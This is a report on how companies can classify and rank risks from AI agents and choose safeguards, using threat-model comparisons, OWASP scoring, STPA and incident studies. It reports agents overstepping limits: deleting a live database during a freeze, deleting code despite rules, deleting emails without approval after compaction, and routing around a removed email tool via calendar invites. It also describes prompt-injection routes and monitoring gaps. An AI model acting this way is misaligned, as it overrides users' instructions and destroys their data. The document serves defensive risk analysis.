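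### The safeguards each view suggests

Someone who classifies risks by mechanism will look for ways to stop the cause. They might filter emails and web pages for planted instructions, vet plugins before installing them, and check text before the agent stores it in memory.

Someone who starts from consequences assumes that one of these causes will eventually get through, and so limits what the agent can do. They might give it read-only access to most records, cap its spending, restrict where it can send data, and require approval for irreversible actions.

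David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues for the second approach in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025). SQL injection is an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent it by sending commands and data to the database separately. Language models don't separate instructions from data, so he thinks it may never be possible to fully prevent prompt injection. He recommends constraining the system's actions with fixed rules enforced outside the model.

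One proposed rule is to reduce a model's privileges to those of any outside party whose content it reads. An agent that read a stranger's email could then make only the payments that the stranger could make. The rule would make an assistant like Copilot less useful, because it would lose access to internal files whenever its search pulled in an outside email. It also wouldn't address an agent's own mistakes.

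Governments have given similar advice. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, published joint guidance in May with the NSA and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the guidance recommends human approval for actions where a mistake would have serious consequences, such as deleting critical records or sending data out of the network, and prioritizes reversibility and containment over efficiency.

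A company can't limit an agent's powers until it knows what they are. *AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) proposes an inventory that records each agent's tools, credentials, memory, approval rules and logs. Dutta and Moharir applied it to 13 open-source agents and found that seven combined high autonomy with powerful tools. They use that combination to decide which agents to review first and don't claim that those seven are unsafe.

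### Loss prevented by each safeguard

The invented company can avoid the argument about headings by estimating how much loss each safeguard would prevent across all five rows. The effects in this table are also invented.

| Safeguard | Assumed effect | Loss prevented per year |
|---|---|---|
| Controls on deletion | Cut deletion losses by 80% | $128,000 |
| Limits on outgoing data | Stop half of all leaks | $120,000 |
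| Input filter | Stops half of all injections | $75,000 |
| Plugin vetting | Stops 60% of malicious plugins | $54,000 |
| Spending cap | Cuts losses from wrong payments by 80% | $40,000 |
| Memory hardening | Affects none of the five risks | $0 |

Both the filter and the limits on outgoing data get credit for preventing a leak caused by an injection, so nobody has to decide whether the incident is mainly an injection or mainly a leak. The manager who put data leaks first would probably have started with the limits on outgoing data, but controls on deletion rank slightly higher. Memory hardening is a sensible item on a general list of safeguards, but it has no value for this company.

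The figures for different safeguards can't be added together, because two safeguards can prevent the same loss. Once the company has limited outgoing data, the expected loss from injected leaks falls to $50,000 a year, so the filter prevents only $50,000 a year instead of $75,000. The loss prevented by plugin vetting falls from $54,000 to $27,000. It therefore makes sense to choose one safeguard, recalculate the figures, and then choose the next.

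The company also has to subtract costs, including the value of work the agent can no longer do. If limits on outgoing data cost $50,000 a year more than a filter, the filter is the better buy.

### When the loss estimates are wrong

One objection is that nobody can fill in these tables for a real agent. Kumar and colleagues count incidents in their registry, but turning that count into a yearly probability would also require knowing how many agents ran without an incident. Losses are hard to estimate too, as the EchoLeak case showed.

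Errors in guessed probabilities can change which safeguards come first. If the true chance of a deletion is 4% instead of 8%, injection overtakes agent error in the ranking by mechanism, and controls on deletion drop from first to third among the safeguards. An error of that size would not be unusual.

Other decisions would stay the same even if the estimates were much further off. Limits on outgoing data prevent more loss than the input filter unless injection is at least 2.8 times as common as the company assumed. If the probabilities are right and the filter works as assumed, the limits only have to stop 31% of leaks to prevent as much loss as the filter. A manager who is unsure of every figure might still be confident that injection is less common than the first threshold and that the limits stop more leaks than the second.

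Rough estimates are therefore useful if the company checks which choices depend on them. Even without estimates, a company that buys a filter first has implicitly judged that injection matters most.

### How well the safeguards hold

The usual objection to safeguards that block specific mechanisms is that attackers will change their methods. David C warns against filtering for known bad phrases, since an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. Limits on consequences don't depend on recognizing the attack, so they should stay effective longer.

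*Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) provides some evidence by testing one defence of each kind in AgentDojo's simulated office. The first marks untrusted text so the model can tell it from instructions, and the second removes dangerous tools from the agent. The paper grades each run by the worst action the attack caused, on a scale from no harm to a chain of increasingly serious actions. The table gives the results for GPT-4o mini. Its last column counts runs whose effects went beyond the user's own files and calendar, for example by reaching an outsider.

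| Defence | Attack success rate, before and after | Runs with effects beyond the user, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Marking untrusted text | 48% to 40% | 62% to 54% |
| Removing dangerous tools | 40% to 0% | 44% to 2% |

Removing tools worked far better, but it left a gap that didn't show up in the attack success rate. In one run, the agent could no longer send email, so it passed on the material by inviting the attacker's address to a calendar event. AgentDojo checked only for an email, so it scored the run as safe. A company that limits outgoing data has to include every tool that can carry a message, including those that are easy to overlook.

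Owiredu-Ashley also reports that marking text made the worst cases more common, with runs at the top two severity levels rising from one to three. With only 50 runs in each condition, both this rise and the fall from 48% to 40% could easily be chance.

GPT-4o mini is also an old, weak model. The same attack caused no harmful action by Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6 even without a defence, so neither safeguard had anything to prevent. (The result for GPT-5.4 is further reason to suspect that the 100% failure rate in Li and colleagues' AgentDojo column is reversed.) A company should test safeguards on the model it uses, and with stronger attacks.

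Defenders of mechanism-side safeguards have several replies. A filter that stops half of all attacks still halves the loss, even if it will need updates. David C notes that attackers usually have to refine an attack, so failed attempts can give them away. Some agents also can't do their job under tight limits. An agent that answers customers' emails must read text from strangers and send text back, so its owner has to rely partly on stopping the attack.

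Limits on consequences also fail in practice. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (2026), a study of public incidents with coding agents, describes a user of Google's Gemini CLI who had set rules forbidding certain commands. The program showed 14 such rules as active, but the agent still deleted a branch of the user's code twice. In three other episodes, a tool blocked something the user had clearly authorized and gave them no way to proceed. Users who are often blocked like this may turn the limits off.

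Approval rules have a different weakness because they require somebody to recognize dangerous actions in advance. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) proposes promises that an insurer could check against an agent's records, such as "no destructive action without consent". The paper applies this promise to the Replit case, where the record would show a violation if Replit had declared the database tool destructive. But if an agent deletes things through a general command line, the system can flag only the unapproved command and can't detect what it deleted.

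The paper also describes an agent that got a folder's path wrong and deleted the user's home directory. A rule requiring approval for that exact command would have prevented this only if the user had noticed the mistake before approving it. Blocking the agent from deleting anything outside the project folder seems safer than asking a busy person to check each command.

Incident records give some support for prioritizing limits on agents' permissions. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) finds that 23 of 72 incidents with real-world harm came from an agent acting on the wrong target, and 21 from authority that nobody checked. The paper recommends least privilege because it limits the damage from such mistakes. Most of the harm involved no attacker, so even a perfect filter for malicious text would not have prevented it.

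### OWASP's severity score

A company that uses a list of mechanisms might try to add the missing consequences by scoring each entry. OWASP offers the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) for this purpose. Version 0.8, from March 2026, starts with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the standard 0–10 severity score for software flaws. CVSS rates how easy a flaw is to exploit and how much it damages confidentiality, integrity and availability, both in the flawed system and in others connected to it.

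AIVSS then raises the score according to what kind of agent has the flaw:

Uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (F / 10) × T

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × M

F is the sum of ten factors, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1. They cover the agent's autonomy, tools, use of natural language, awareness of context, unpredictability, opacity, memory, ability to change identity, links to other agents, and ability to modify itself. T is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if someone has demonstrated an exploit, and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. M is 1 with weak safeguards, 0.83 with partial ones and 0.67 with strong ones.

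In one of OWASP's examples, malware on a maintenance laptop feeds false data to an agent that runs a water treatment plant, and the agent shuts off a city's water. The flaw has a CVSS score of 6.9, F is 7.5, and T is 0.97. The uplift is 3.1 × 0.75 × 0.97, or about 2.26. With weak safeguards the final score is 9.2, so the flaw moves from "medium" to "critical".

That seems right, but the harm to people left without water adds almost nothing to the score. The CVSS rating covers damage to the plant's own system and records no impact beyond it. The uplift depends on the agent's design, so it doesn't measure harm to the city either. OWASP gives the same factor total, 7.5, to a public relations agent that leaks company information and to a system that impersonates someone to extort a chief executive. The extortion case gets a final score of 9.3, slightly higher than the score for the city's water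 supply.

OWASP warns against reading meaning into small differences in score, because scores within one severity band count as equal and differences between scores don't measure financial loss. But seven of its ten examples are rated critical and the other three high, so the bands are little help to a manager choosing among them.

AIVSS therefore restores only the consequences for computer systems. Even for these, the starting CVSS score can be low. *SkillVetBench* (2026) studied malicious "skills" (add-ons for agents) and found that those exposing data averaged a CVSS score of 1.84, the lowest of seven categories. Yet data exposure is the costliest consequence for the invented company.

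The score also doesn't measure how often a failure will happen, since T reflects only how far the exploit has developed. It fits accidents badly because CVSS scores depend partly on what access an attacker needs. When OWASP scored a defect that leaves gaps in an agent's logs, it had to treat the gaps as something a person would trigger.

The choice of formula has a large effect on severity ratings. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a protocol for payments by agents, used version 0.5 of the formula, which averaged the CVSS score with the agent factors. One threat with a CVSS score of 8.9 received a 6.3, or "medium". With the same inputs, version 0.8 would give about 9.3, or "critical".

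AIVSS is more useful for suggesting what to fix. In another example, an attacker gradually shifts an online assistant's goal until it gives inaccurate answers. This scores 2.1 under CVSS but 7.1 under AIVSS. When the uplift is this large, OWASP advises companies to constrain the agent instead of concentrating on the flaw. The arithmetic supports this, because removing the assistant's long-term memory would lower the AIVSS score to 6.3, about the same as reducing the CVSS score to zero. So a company that starts with a list of mechanisms can use the score to find the limits that a list of consequences would have suggested. But the AIVSS score would be the same whether the assistant recommended films or advised on medicine doses.

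### Consequence-driven cyber-informed engineering

Idaho National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, developed a method that reverses the order and starts from the outcomes an organization can't accept. The laboratory designed the method, called consequence-driven cyber-informed engineering (CCE), for power grids, pipelines and other infrastructure. According to the laboratory's own account, *Consequence-driven Cyber-informed engineering* (Oberhaus, 2025), its researchers had spent years finding and closing security flaws and concluded that fixing all of them was impossible.

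CCE has four phases:

1. choose the events that would be catastrophic
2. map the systems and dependencies behind each event
3. work out how an attacker would cause it
4. remove that possibility, or reduce the damage if removal is impractical

*CCE Phase 1* (Freeman, Johnson and St. Michel, 2020) tells the team to assume that a skilled attacker already has access and every password. The team then ranks events by impact and mostly ignores how likely an attack is. It rates each event as 0, 1, 3 or 5 on several criteria, weighted by importance.

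Their worked example is an accident at a power plant, where a power interruption disabled the control system. Oil pumps failed to start, and the damage to a steam turbine cost $12 million in repairs and $30 million in lost income. The terms below are area affected, duration, breadth, confidence in the restored system, safety and cost:

3(1) + 3(5) + 3(3) + 2(3) + 2(1) + 1(3) = 38

The maximum is 70, so the event scores 54%. Using an accident here is reasonable because an attacker might cause the same failure on purpose.

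The weights contain judgements that are easy to miss. In this example, a long outage alone adds 15 points, while loss of life adds at most 10. Freeman and colleagues tell each organization to set its own weights, and one that cares most about safety should change these.

In the fourth phase, CCE distinguishes protections from mitigations. A protection makes it impossible to cause the outcome by digital means, while a mitigation helps people detect, contain or recover from it. The laboratory's example of a protection is a float switch in a storage tank. If the liquid rises too high, the switch physically cuts power to the pump, whatever command the computer sends. AIVSS cannot represent this difference because even a perfect safeguard reduces its score by only a third, which would leave the city's water supply at 6.1.

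The method can also be applied outside power plants. The invented company might decide that it couldn't survive a $2 million loss, which would put database deletion first. It would then assume that the agent will someday issue the delete command, through error or attack, and ask what would let the command succeed. Giving the agent credentials that can't delete records would be a protection, while backups would be a mitigation because the deletion could still happen.

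Ranking by impact avoids the guessed probabilities but can leave out ordinary failures. A leak caused by agent error, which would cost the company $0.5 million and has a 10% chance of happening each year, would probably never reach the list. As with the severe-outcome thresholds in AI developers' safety frameworks, the company needs another process for such failures. Freeman and colleagues accept this, since they intend CCE for threats beyond those that routine security can handle.

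Data leaks are also harder to rule out than deletions. An agent that writes to customers needs a way to send text, and no simple automatic cutoff can distinguish a helpful reply from one that contains somebody else's records. The closest substitute is to keep the most sensitive records where the agent can't read them, which works only if its job doesn't require them.

There is little evidence that CCE reduces losses. Oberhaus reports a successful trial with Florida Power and Light and more than 35 training and security engagements with utilities and defence sites. In one project, a team examined thousands of miles of gas pipeline and identified a handful of compressor stations and digital systems that needed better security. This is good evidence that the method can narrow a long list of weaknesses. But Oberhaus doesn't compare losses between organizations that used CCE and similar ones that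 didn't, and catastrophic attacks are so rare that such a comparison might take decades.

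## Looking for new and compound harms

A company can only choose safeguards against risks that somebody has thought of. Its list of risks will usually lack harms that nobody had seen when it was written. It may also lack compound harms, in which several failures together cause a harm that none would cause alone.

### Microsoft's seven new categories

*Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* (Bryan, Severi and colleagues, April 2025) lists 27 ways agents can fail. It comes from Microsoft's red team, which attacks the company's own AI systems to find weaknesses. The paper separates security failures, which damage confidentiality, integrity or availability, from safety failures, which mostly harm users or society. It also separates "novel" failures, which occur only in agents, from "existing" ones, which agents share with other AI systems.

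The list was partly a forecast, since the team considered systems that nobody had built yet. In one example, an agent whose job is to add entries to a database finds the storage nearly full and deletes all the existing entries to make room. Three months later, Replit's agent deleted a live database, though apparently for a different reason.

In June 2026 the team added seven categories. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* attributes the revision to four developments. Open-source agents spread quickly, and an audit of OpenClaw soon after its launch found 512 vulnerabilities. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) became the usual way to connect models to outside tools, and researchers published 99 flaws in MCP-related software in 2025. Agents that read a screen and click on things moved from research into products. Finally, the red team had a year of results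 from testing deployed agents.

The table compares each new category with the closest one from 2025. Some of these matches are debatable.

| New category | What happens | Closest 2025 category | New or finer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic supply chain compromise | An outside plugin or tool carries plain-language instructions that change the agent's behaviour | Function compromise | New route |
| Goal hijacking | Instructions that seem to fit the task redirect the agent's goal | Agent compromise | Finer |
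| Inter-agent trust escalation | A compromised agent claims a false identity or extra permissions, and another agent believes it | Agent impersonation, incorrect permissions | Finer |
| Visual attack on a computer-use agent | Text or images on a screen carry instructions that a person wouldn't notice | Cross-domain prompt injection | New route |
| Session context contamination | Material planted early in a session biases later steps | Memory poisoning | New pattern |
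| MCP and plugin abuse | An attacker exploits the way these protocols describe and trust tools | Function compromise | Finer |
| Capability or architecture disclosure | The agent reveals its tools, prompt structure or approval rules | None | Old chatbot problem, now more serious |

Even the visual attack is not entirely new. Microsoft sees no meaningful precedent for it in the first version, but that version's definition of cross-domain prompt injection (Microsoft's name for indirect prompt injection) already covered any data source the agent reads. The separate category is still useful because a filter that checks a page's text may miss words inside an image.

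The case for separating supply chain compromise from MCP abuse is weaker. A poisoned tool description on an outside server fits both categories, and many of the same defences apply, such as verifying where a tool came from and pinning its version.

All seven additions involve somebody manipulating or probing the agent. The 2025 list had 11 safety failures, many of which need no attacker, and the revision added no more. This may be because a red team looks for failures by attacking. Microsoft also reports that the year's findings proved some of its predictions wrong, but the announcement doesn't list any dropped categories. Adding a category is probably easier than showing that nobody needs an old one.

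### Why AgentDoG's list of harms hardly grew

AgentDoG labels sources, failure modes and harms separately, so its revisions give some idea of which parts of a classification change fastest.

| Axis | January 2026 | November 2026 | Sub-labels in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk sources | 8 | 18 | 56 |
| Failure modes | 14 | 21 | 50 |
| Harms | 10 | 11 | None |

The failure-mode totals understate how much the list grew. The January table in *AgentDoG* has 11 rows, and the total of 14 counts four kinds of improper tool use separately. *AgentDoG2* counts those four as one, so by the November method the list grew from 11 to 21.

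Some of the new sources subdivide older categories. For example, an instruction planted in a code repository would previously have counted as indirect prompt injection. Other sources had no obvious place before, such as an attacker blocking every permitted way to finish a task while leaving forbidden ways open.

The harm list's slow growth has two plausible explanations. Attackers may keep inventing methods while people go on losing the same things, such as money, privacy and health. Or the harm categories may be so broad that nearly any new case fits an existing one.

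Real incidents give some support to the first explanation. The study of 499 generative AI incidents described earlier had to add only one new kind of harm to its starting lists, but several new failure modes for the ways people use AI. AgentDoG's growth is weaker evidence, because the November revision was meant to cover hidden manipulation, broken permissions and loss of control, which are all about how things go wrong. The team also used the sub-labels to generate varied test runs, which gave it more reason to divide causes finely than harms.

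There is good evidence for the second explanation too. AgentDoG's privacy category covers both a leaked password and a leaked medical diagnosis. The owner can change the password in minutes, but there is no similar fix for the diagnosis. The effects in Microsoft's 2025 list are even less informative. Bryan and colleagues define eight effects and assign the same six to every novel security failure they list. These effects therefore don't distinguish an agent that impersonates another from an attacker who tampers with how a company creates new agents.

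*AgentDoG 1.5* added one new harm to AgentDoG's list, a compliance category for OpenClaw. People approve some of OpenClaw's actions and may need a record of the approvals. If an agent had destroyed such a record in January, a labeller would probably have chosen "security and system integrity", which doesn't capture the company's inability to show who authorized what. This suggests that a list of harms needs a new category when people have a new kind of thing to lose, which presumably happens less often than the invention of a new attack.

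Both explanations seem partly right. The broad kinds of loss are fairly stable, but the categories can't show changes within each kind, such as a shift from small leaks to large ones. A company could keep its harm categories and also record the amount lost, the number of people affected and whether the damage is reversible. *AgentDoG2* does a little of this by separately recording whether a harm was only potential, exposed someone to danger or occurred.

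### Chains of ordinary steps

Microsoft's red team found that a series of steps could lead to a serious outcome even when no single step clearly called for review. In some cases, one piece of outside content led to stolen data or access to other systems without anyone doing anything after starting the agent. Asking a person for approval often failed to prevent these outcomes.

These attacks combined several of the team's categories. An agent could store an injected instruction in its memory and carry it into later sessions, so the attacker had to succeed only once. Many of the most damaging attacks depended on details the agent had revealed about its own design.

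Microsoft concludes that detecting such chains requires analysing the whole session, which most of the systems it tested could not do. It reports no counts, only descriptions such as "high frequency". Because a red team looks for chains that work, its results also can't show how often these chains happen outside tests.

Some chains need no attack. In an example from *AgentDoG2*, a vendor's claim that the finance department approved a transfer is recorded as unverified. When the agent later summarizes its work, it leaves out the word "unverified". A later step treats the summary as a valid approval and releases the money.

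### Rules that disappear from summaries

The same thing can happen to a user's instructions during compaction, when the agent replaces a long conversation with a summary.

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent an inbox and asked it to suggest emails to delete, but not to act until told. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction, when it received a scripted message to carry on, such as "continue", it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions.

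The summaries had kept the instruction in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions without the instruction (37%) and 2 of the 25 with it (8%). Repeating the instruction straight after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13, so the missing instruction was not the only problem. In one session, the summary had also changed the task from suggesting deletions to making them.

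*Governance Decay* found a similar pattern across seven models and nine tasks. No model broke the rule while the full conversation was available, but after compaction the models broke it in 30% of runs. In 81 compacted runs that were checked more closely, the models broke the rule in 40% of those where the summary had dropped it and in none where the summary had kept it.

In another of the paper's tests, some models continued from summaries written by other models. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 7% of runs with its own summary and 53% of runs with a DeepSeek model's summary. There were only 15 runs of each kind, but the difference is large. Someone who tested GLM-5.1 only with its own summaries could easily conclude that it was reliable.

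This is a compound harm because it occurs only when the summary drops a rule and the agent then has an opportunity to break it. Testing each part separately can miss the problem, since the agent obeys the rules in its context and the summary preserves the task.

A company's own rules are the most vulnerable to compaction. In *Governance Decay*, compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for rules such as a spending limit, but by only 6 points for safety norms that models often follow without being told. Compaction had no effect on violations when the rule was in the system message, the standing instructions that the software preserved.

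Ordinary performance scores can hide the loss of rules. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* studied agents that had to rebuild a program under three rules against cheating. On average, about one rule was missing after the first summary and about two after the tenth. For the two models with the largest context windows, summarizing earlier and more often barely changed the task scores, probably because the agent could still reread its files.

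Papers disagree about why agents lose rules. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that the cause is rewriting the history rather than shortening it. It cites an experiment in which agents solved as many coding tasks when old tool outputs were replaced with placeholders as when they were summarized. This is weak evidence, since an agent can solve a task while breaking a rule. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* also points out that both methods in that experiment kept the original task prompt, so neither could have lost the rules in it. When Wang and colleagues kept only the last five turns, which shortens the history without rewriting it, almost none of the rules they had placed at the start survived.

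The remedy is less controversial. Wang and colleagues extracted the rules separately and added them to each summary, which preserved more than 90% of them. *Governance Decay* restored the rule after every compaction, and violations fell to zero in its main test.

None of Microsoft's seven additions covers this failure. Session context contamination comes closest, but its definition requires an adversary. Li and colleagues do list the loss of safety instructions as a risk, under memory and state.

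### What one label per case leaves out

Suppose a labeller has to choose one category for the emails that the agent deleted after compaction. "Memory failure", "unapproved action" and "lost data" would all be accurate, but none would show that the missing rule led to the deletion. If labellers chose different categories for similar cases, the problem would look rare in each category.

A single label hides new failures in a similar way, because the labeller picks the nearest existing category and the record doesn't show that it fitted badly. *AgentDoG 1.5* adds categories partly to avoid forcing new risks into existing categories that may be misleading.

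AgentDoG2 assigns a single primary label per axis, which leaves much of the same problem. The paper describes five additional scenarios, including the unverified payment, and lists two harms for all five and two failure modes for four. In four of the five scenarios, the second harm listed is the new compliance category, so a count of primary harms alone might include little of the one harm the team added.

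Recording the failure as a short sequence would help, such as "the summary dropped the instruction, the agent deleted emails without approval, and the user lost them." An engineer can see two places to intervene, and labellers can label each step. This takes more work than applying a single label, so a company might do it only for serious incidents and cases that labellers found hard to classify.

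When several agents work together, a full record of one agent's run may not be enough. According to Li and colleagues, Hammond and colleagues (2025) identified seven risk factors for such systems. The survey lists collusion, leaks between agents, cascading failures, poor coordination and harmful behaviour that no agent's designer intended. Some of these risks don't exist for an agent working alone.

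Suppose one agent orders stock when supplies are low and another cancels orders when cash is low. Each follows its instructions, but together they might place and cancel the same order every day, and the company would pay a fee each time. A reviewer who examined the two agents' records separately could label every run safe. OWASP's category for cascading failures would not fit well, because there is no initial fault to spread.

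Multi-agent research therefore also classifies interactions between agents. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) reports that Cemri and colleagues (2025) examined more than 1,600 runs from seven multi-agent frameworks and sorted 14 failure modes into three groups. One group covers failures between agents, such as breakdowns in communication and conflicting objectives.

### A procedure that starts from losses

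Safety engineers have a method for finding failures of this kind, called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). They have used it on systems such as aircraft and medical infusion pumps. Like the consequence-driven method from Idaho National Laboratory, it begins with outcomes that people want to avoid, but it doesn't assume an attacker. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) describes four stages:

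1. identify the losses, and the hazards (states of the system) that could lead to them
2. map who or what controls each part of the system, and what feedback they get
3. ask how each command could become unsafe
4. work out what could cause each unsafe command

For example, an agent might maintain a company's customer database and be able to delete records. The company wants neither to permanently lose records it needs nor to keep personal data that a customer has asked it to erase. The corresponding hazards are that live records are missing with no usable copy, and that personal data remains after it should have been erased.

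Next, the analyst draws the control structure. An employee gives the agent instructions and can tell it to stop. The agent sends commands to the database, receives results, and reports back to the employee. The drawing should also include the backup system and the program that summarizes the agent's history, because both affect the information the agent has when it decides to delete something.

The analyst then considers four ways the delete command could be unsafe. The last two columns of the table belong to the fourth stage, where the analyst looks for causes and turns them into requirements.

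| How the command is unsafe | Example | Possible cause | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is missing | The agent doesn't erase a customer's data on request | The request went to a mailbox the agent can't read | Track each request until the database confirms the erasure |
| It shouldn't happen | The agent deletes live records during a freeze | A summary dropped the freeze | Make the database refuse deletions during a freeze |
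| It comes at the wrong time | The agent deletes old records before the backup is complete | The backup tool reports that it has started, and the agent treats this as finished | Allow deletion only after someone has tested the backup |
| It lasts too long | The agent continues deleting after the employee says stop | The message waits until the current batch ends | Cut off the agent's database access immediately |

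*From Silos to Systems* (2024) lists five parts of a full description of an unsafe command: the controller, the command, the way it is unsafe, the context and the hazard. In the second row, the agent (controller) deletes records (command) when it shouldn't (way), during a freeze (context), so live records are gone with no usable copy (hazard). Stating the context helps because the same command might be harmless outside a freeze.

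The analyst repeats this for the other commands, including those from people. At Replit, the freeze was a command from the user. An analyst tracing it through the system would probably have noticed that nothing enforced it.

In the last row of the table, no component fails. The employee sends the right message, the queue delivers it in order, and the agent obeys it when it arrives. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) makes the general point that a loss can occur while every component in the control loop is operating properly.

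### Starting from components instead

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works in the opposite direction, starting with a list of the system's components. The analyst asks how each could fail and traces the effects. In the same database agent, the model might misread an instruction, a backup might fail, or someone might steal the agent's password. This works well for finding individual faults, each of which has an obvious owner.

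FMEA would probably miss the delayed stop message, because no component failed. It could find the dropped freeze, but only if the analyst included the summarizing program and counted keeping the user's rules as one of its functions. Many people would check only whether the summary let the agent continue its work.

Bryan and colleagues made Microsoft's 2025 list using an FMEA, along with tests, interviews and reviews of planned systems. They found ten failures that they considered unique to agents, so lists written for chatbots would have lacked them. One is the loss of an organization's knowledge. In their example, a company hands its financial records to an agent system, the provider goes out of business, and nobody at the company remembers how to do the accounts. FMEA can therefore find slow harms that involve no attacker, if the analyst looks beyond broken parts.

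Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied STPA and two related methods to a coding agent inside a hypothetical AI company. They decided against FMEA because it is less suited to risks that come from interactions between components. Using STPA, they identified cases where staff shut an agent down too late because the company's procedure was slow or a warning took too long to reach them.

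The related methods revealed other gaps. Published safety frameworks named someone who could expand an agent's deployment, but nobody who could reduce it. Monitoring could report on a session after the company had accepted the agent's code, and it might still be set up for the old model after the company switched to a new one. Carlucci and colleagues argue that testing the model alone would not reveal these problems, which seems right, since none of them is a property of the model.

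Carlucci and colleagues relied on public documents, so their study doesn't show that any company has these weaknesses. They acknowledge that other analysts could reasonably draw the system differently and find different hazards. They used a language model to suggest loss scenarios, which may have influenced what they considered. Because they didn't carry out an FMEA of the same system, the study doesn't show how much more STPA would find than FMEA.

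An analysis can miss failures in anything left outside its system boundary. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to an AI tool that helps engineers carry out STPA. An analyst using such a tool normally studies the target system, such as an aircraft, and assumes the tool works. Including the tool revealed that it might fail to log a call to the model, or might email a report with validation errors unresolved. Someone analysing the database agent should likewise include any program they use to monitor or label its failures.

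### Signs of a blind spot

Few companies will run a full STPA every time an agent changes, but their own incident records can show when a classification needs attention. One sign is a growing share of cases under "other", though a small rise, such as from five cases in 50 to eight in 50, could easily be chance. An "other" category matters more if several of its cases need the same response, because they could then form a useful new category. A large one, like that in the Agent Incident Registry, is not necessarily a problem, since its cases may be unrelated.

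If the list has no "other" category, the company can't get this warning from it. The company could instead ask labellers to mark how well each case fits its category, and review the poor fits every few months.

Many cases with several labels, as in the registry, are another sign. Two labels that keep appearing together may overlap in meaning, but the reviewer should also check the order of events to see whether one failure regularly leads to the other, as a dropped rule can lead to an unapproved deletion. If it does, the company should test the whole sequence.

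The most direct sign of a new or compound harm is an incident that no existing test would have caught. After each incident or near miss, someone can look for the test that should have failed. If there isn't one, they can use the incident to write it. If there is one and the agent passed, the test may be too short or too simple. For example, an agent that deletes emails only after its context is compacted will pass any test that ends before the first compaction.
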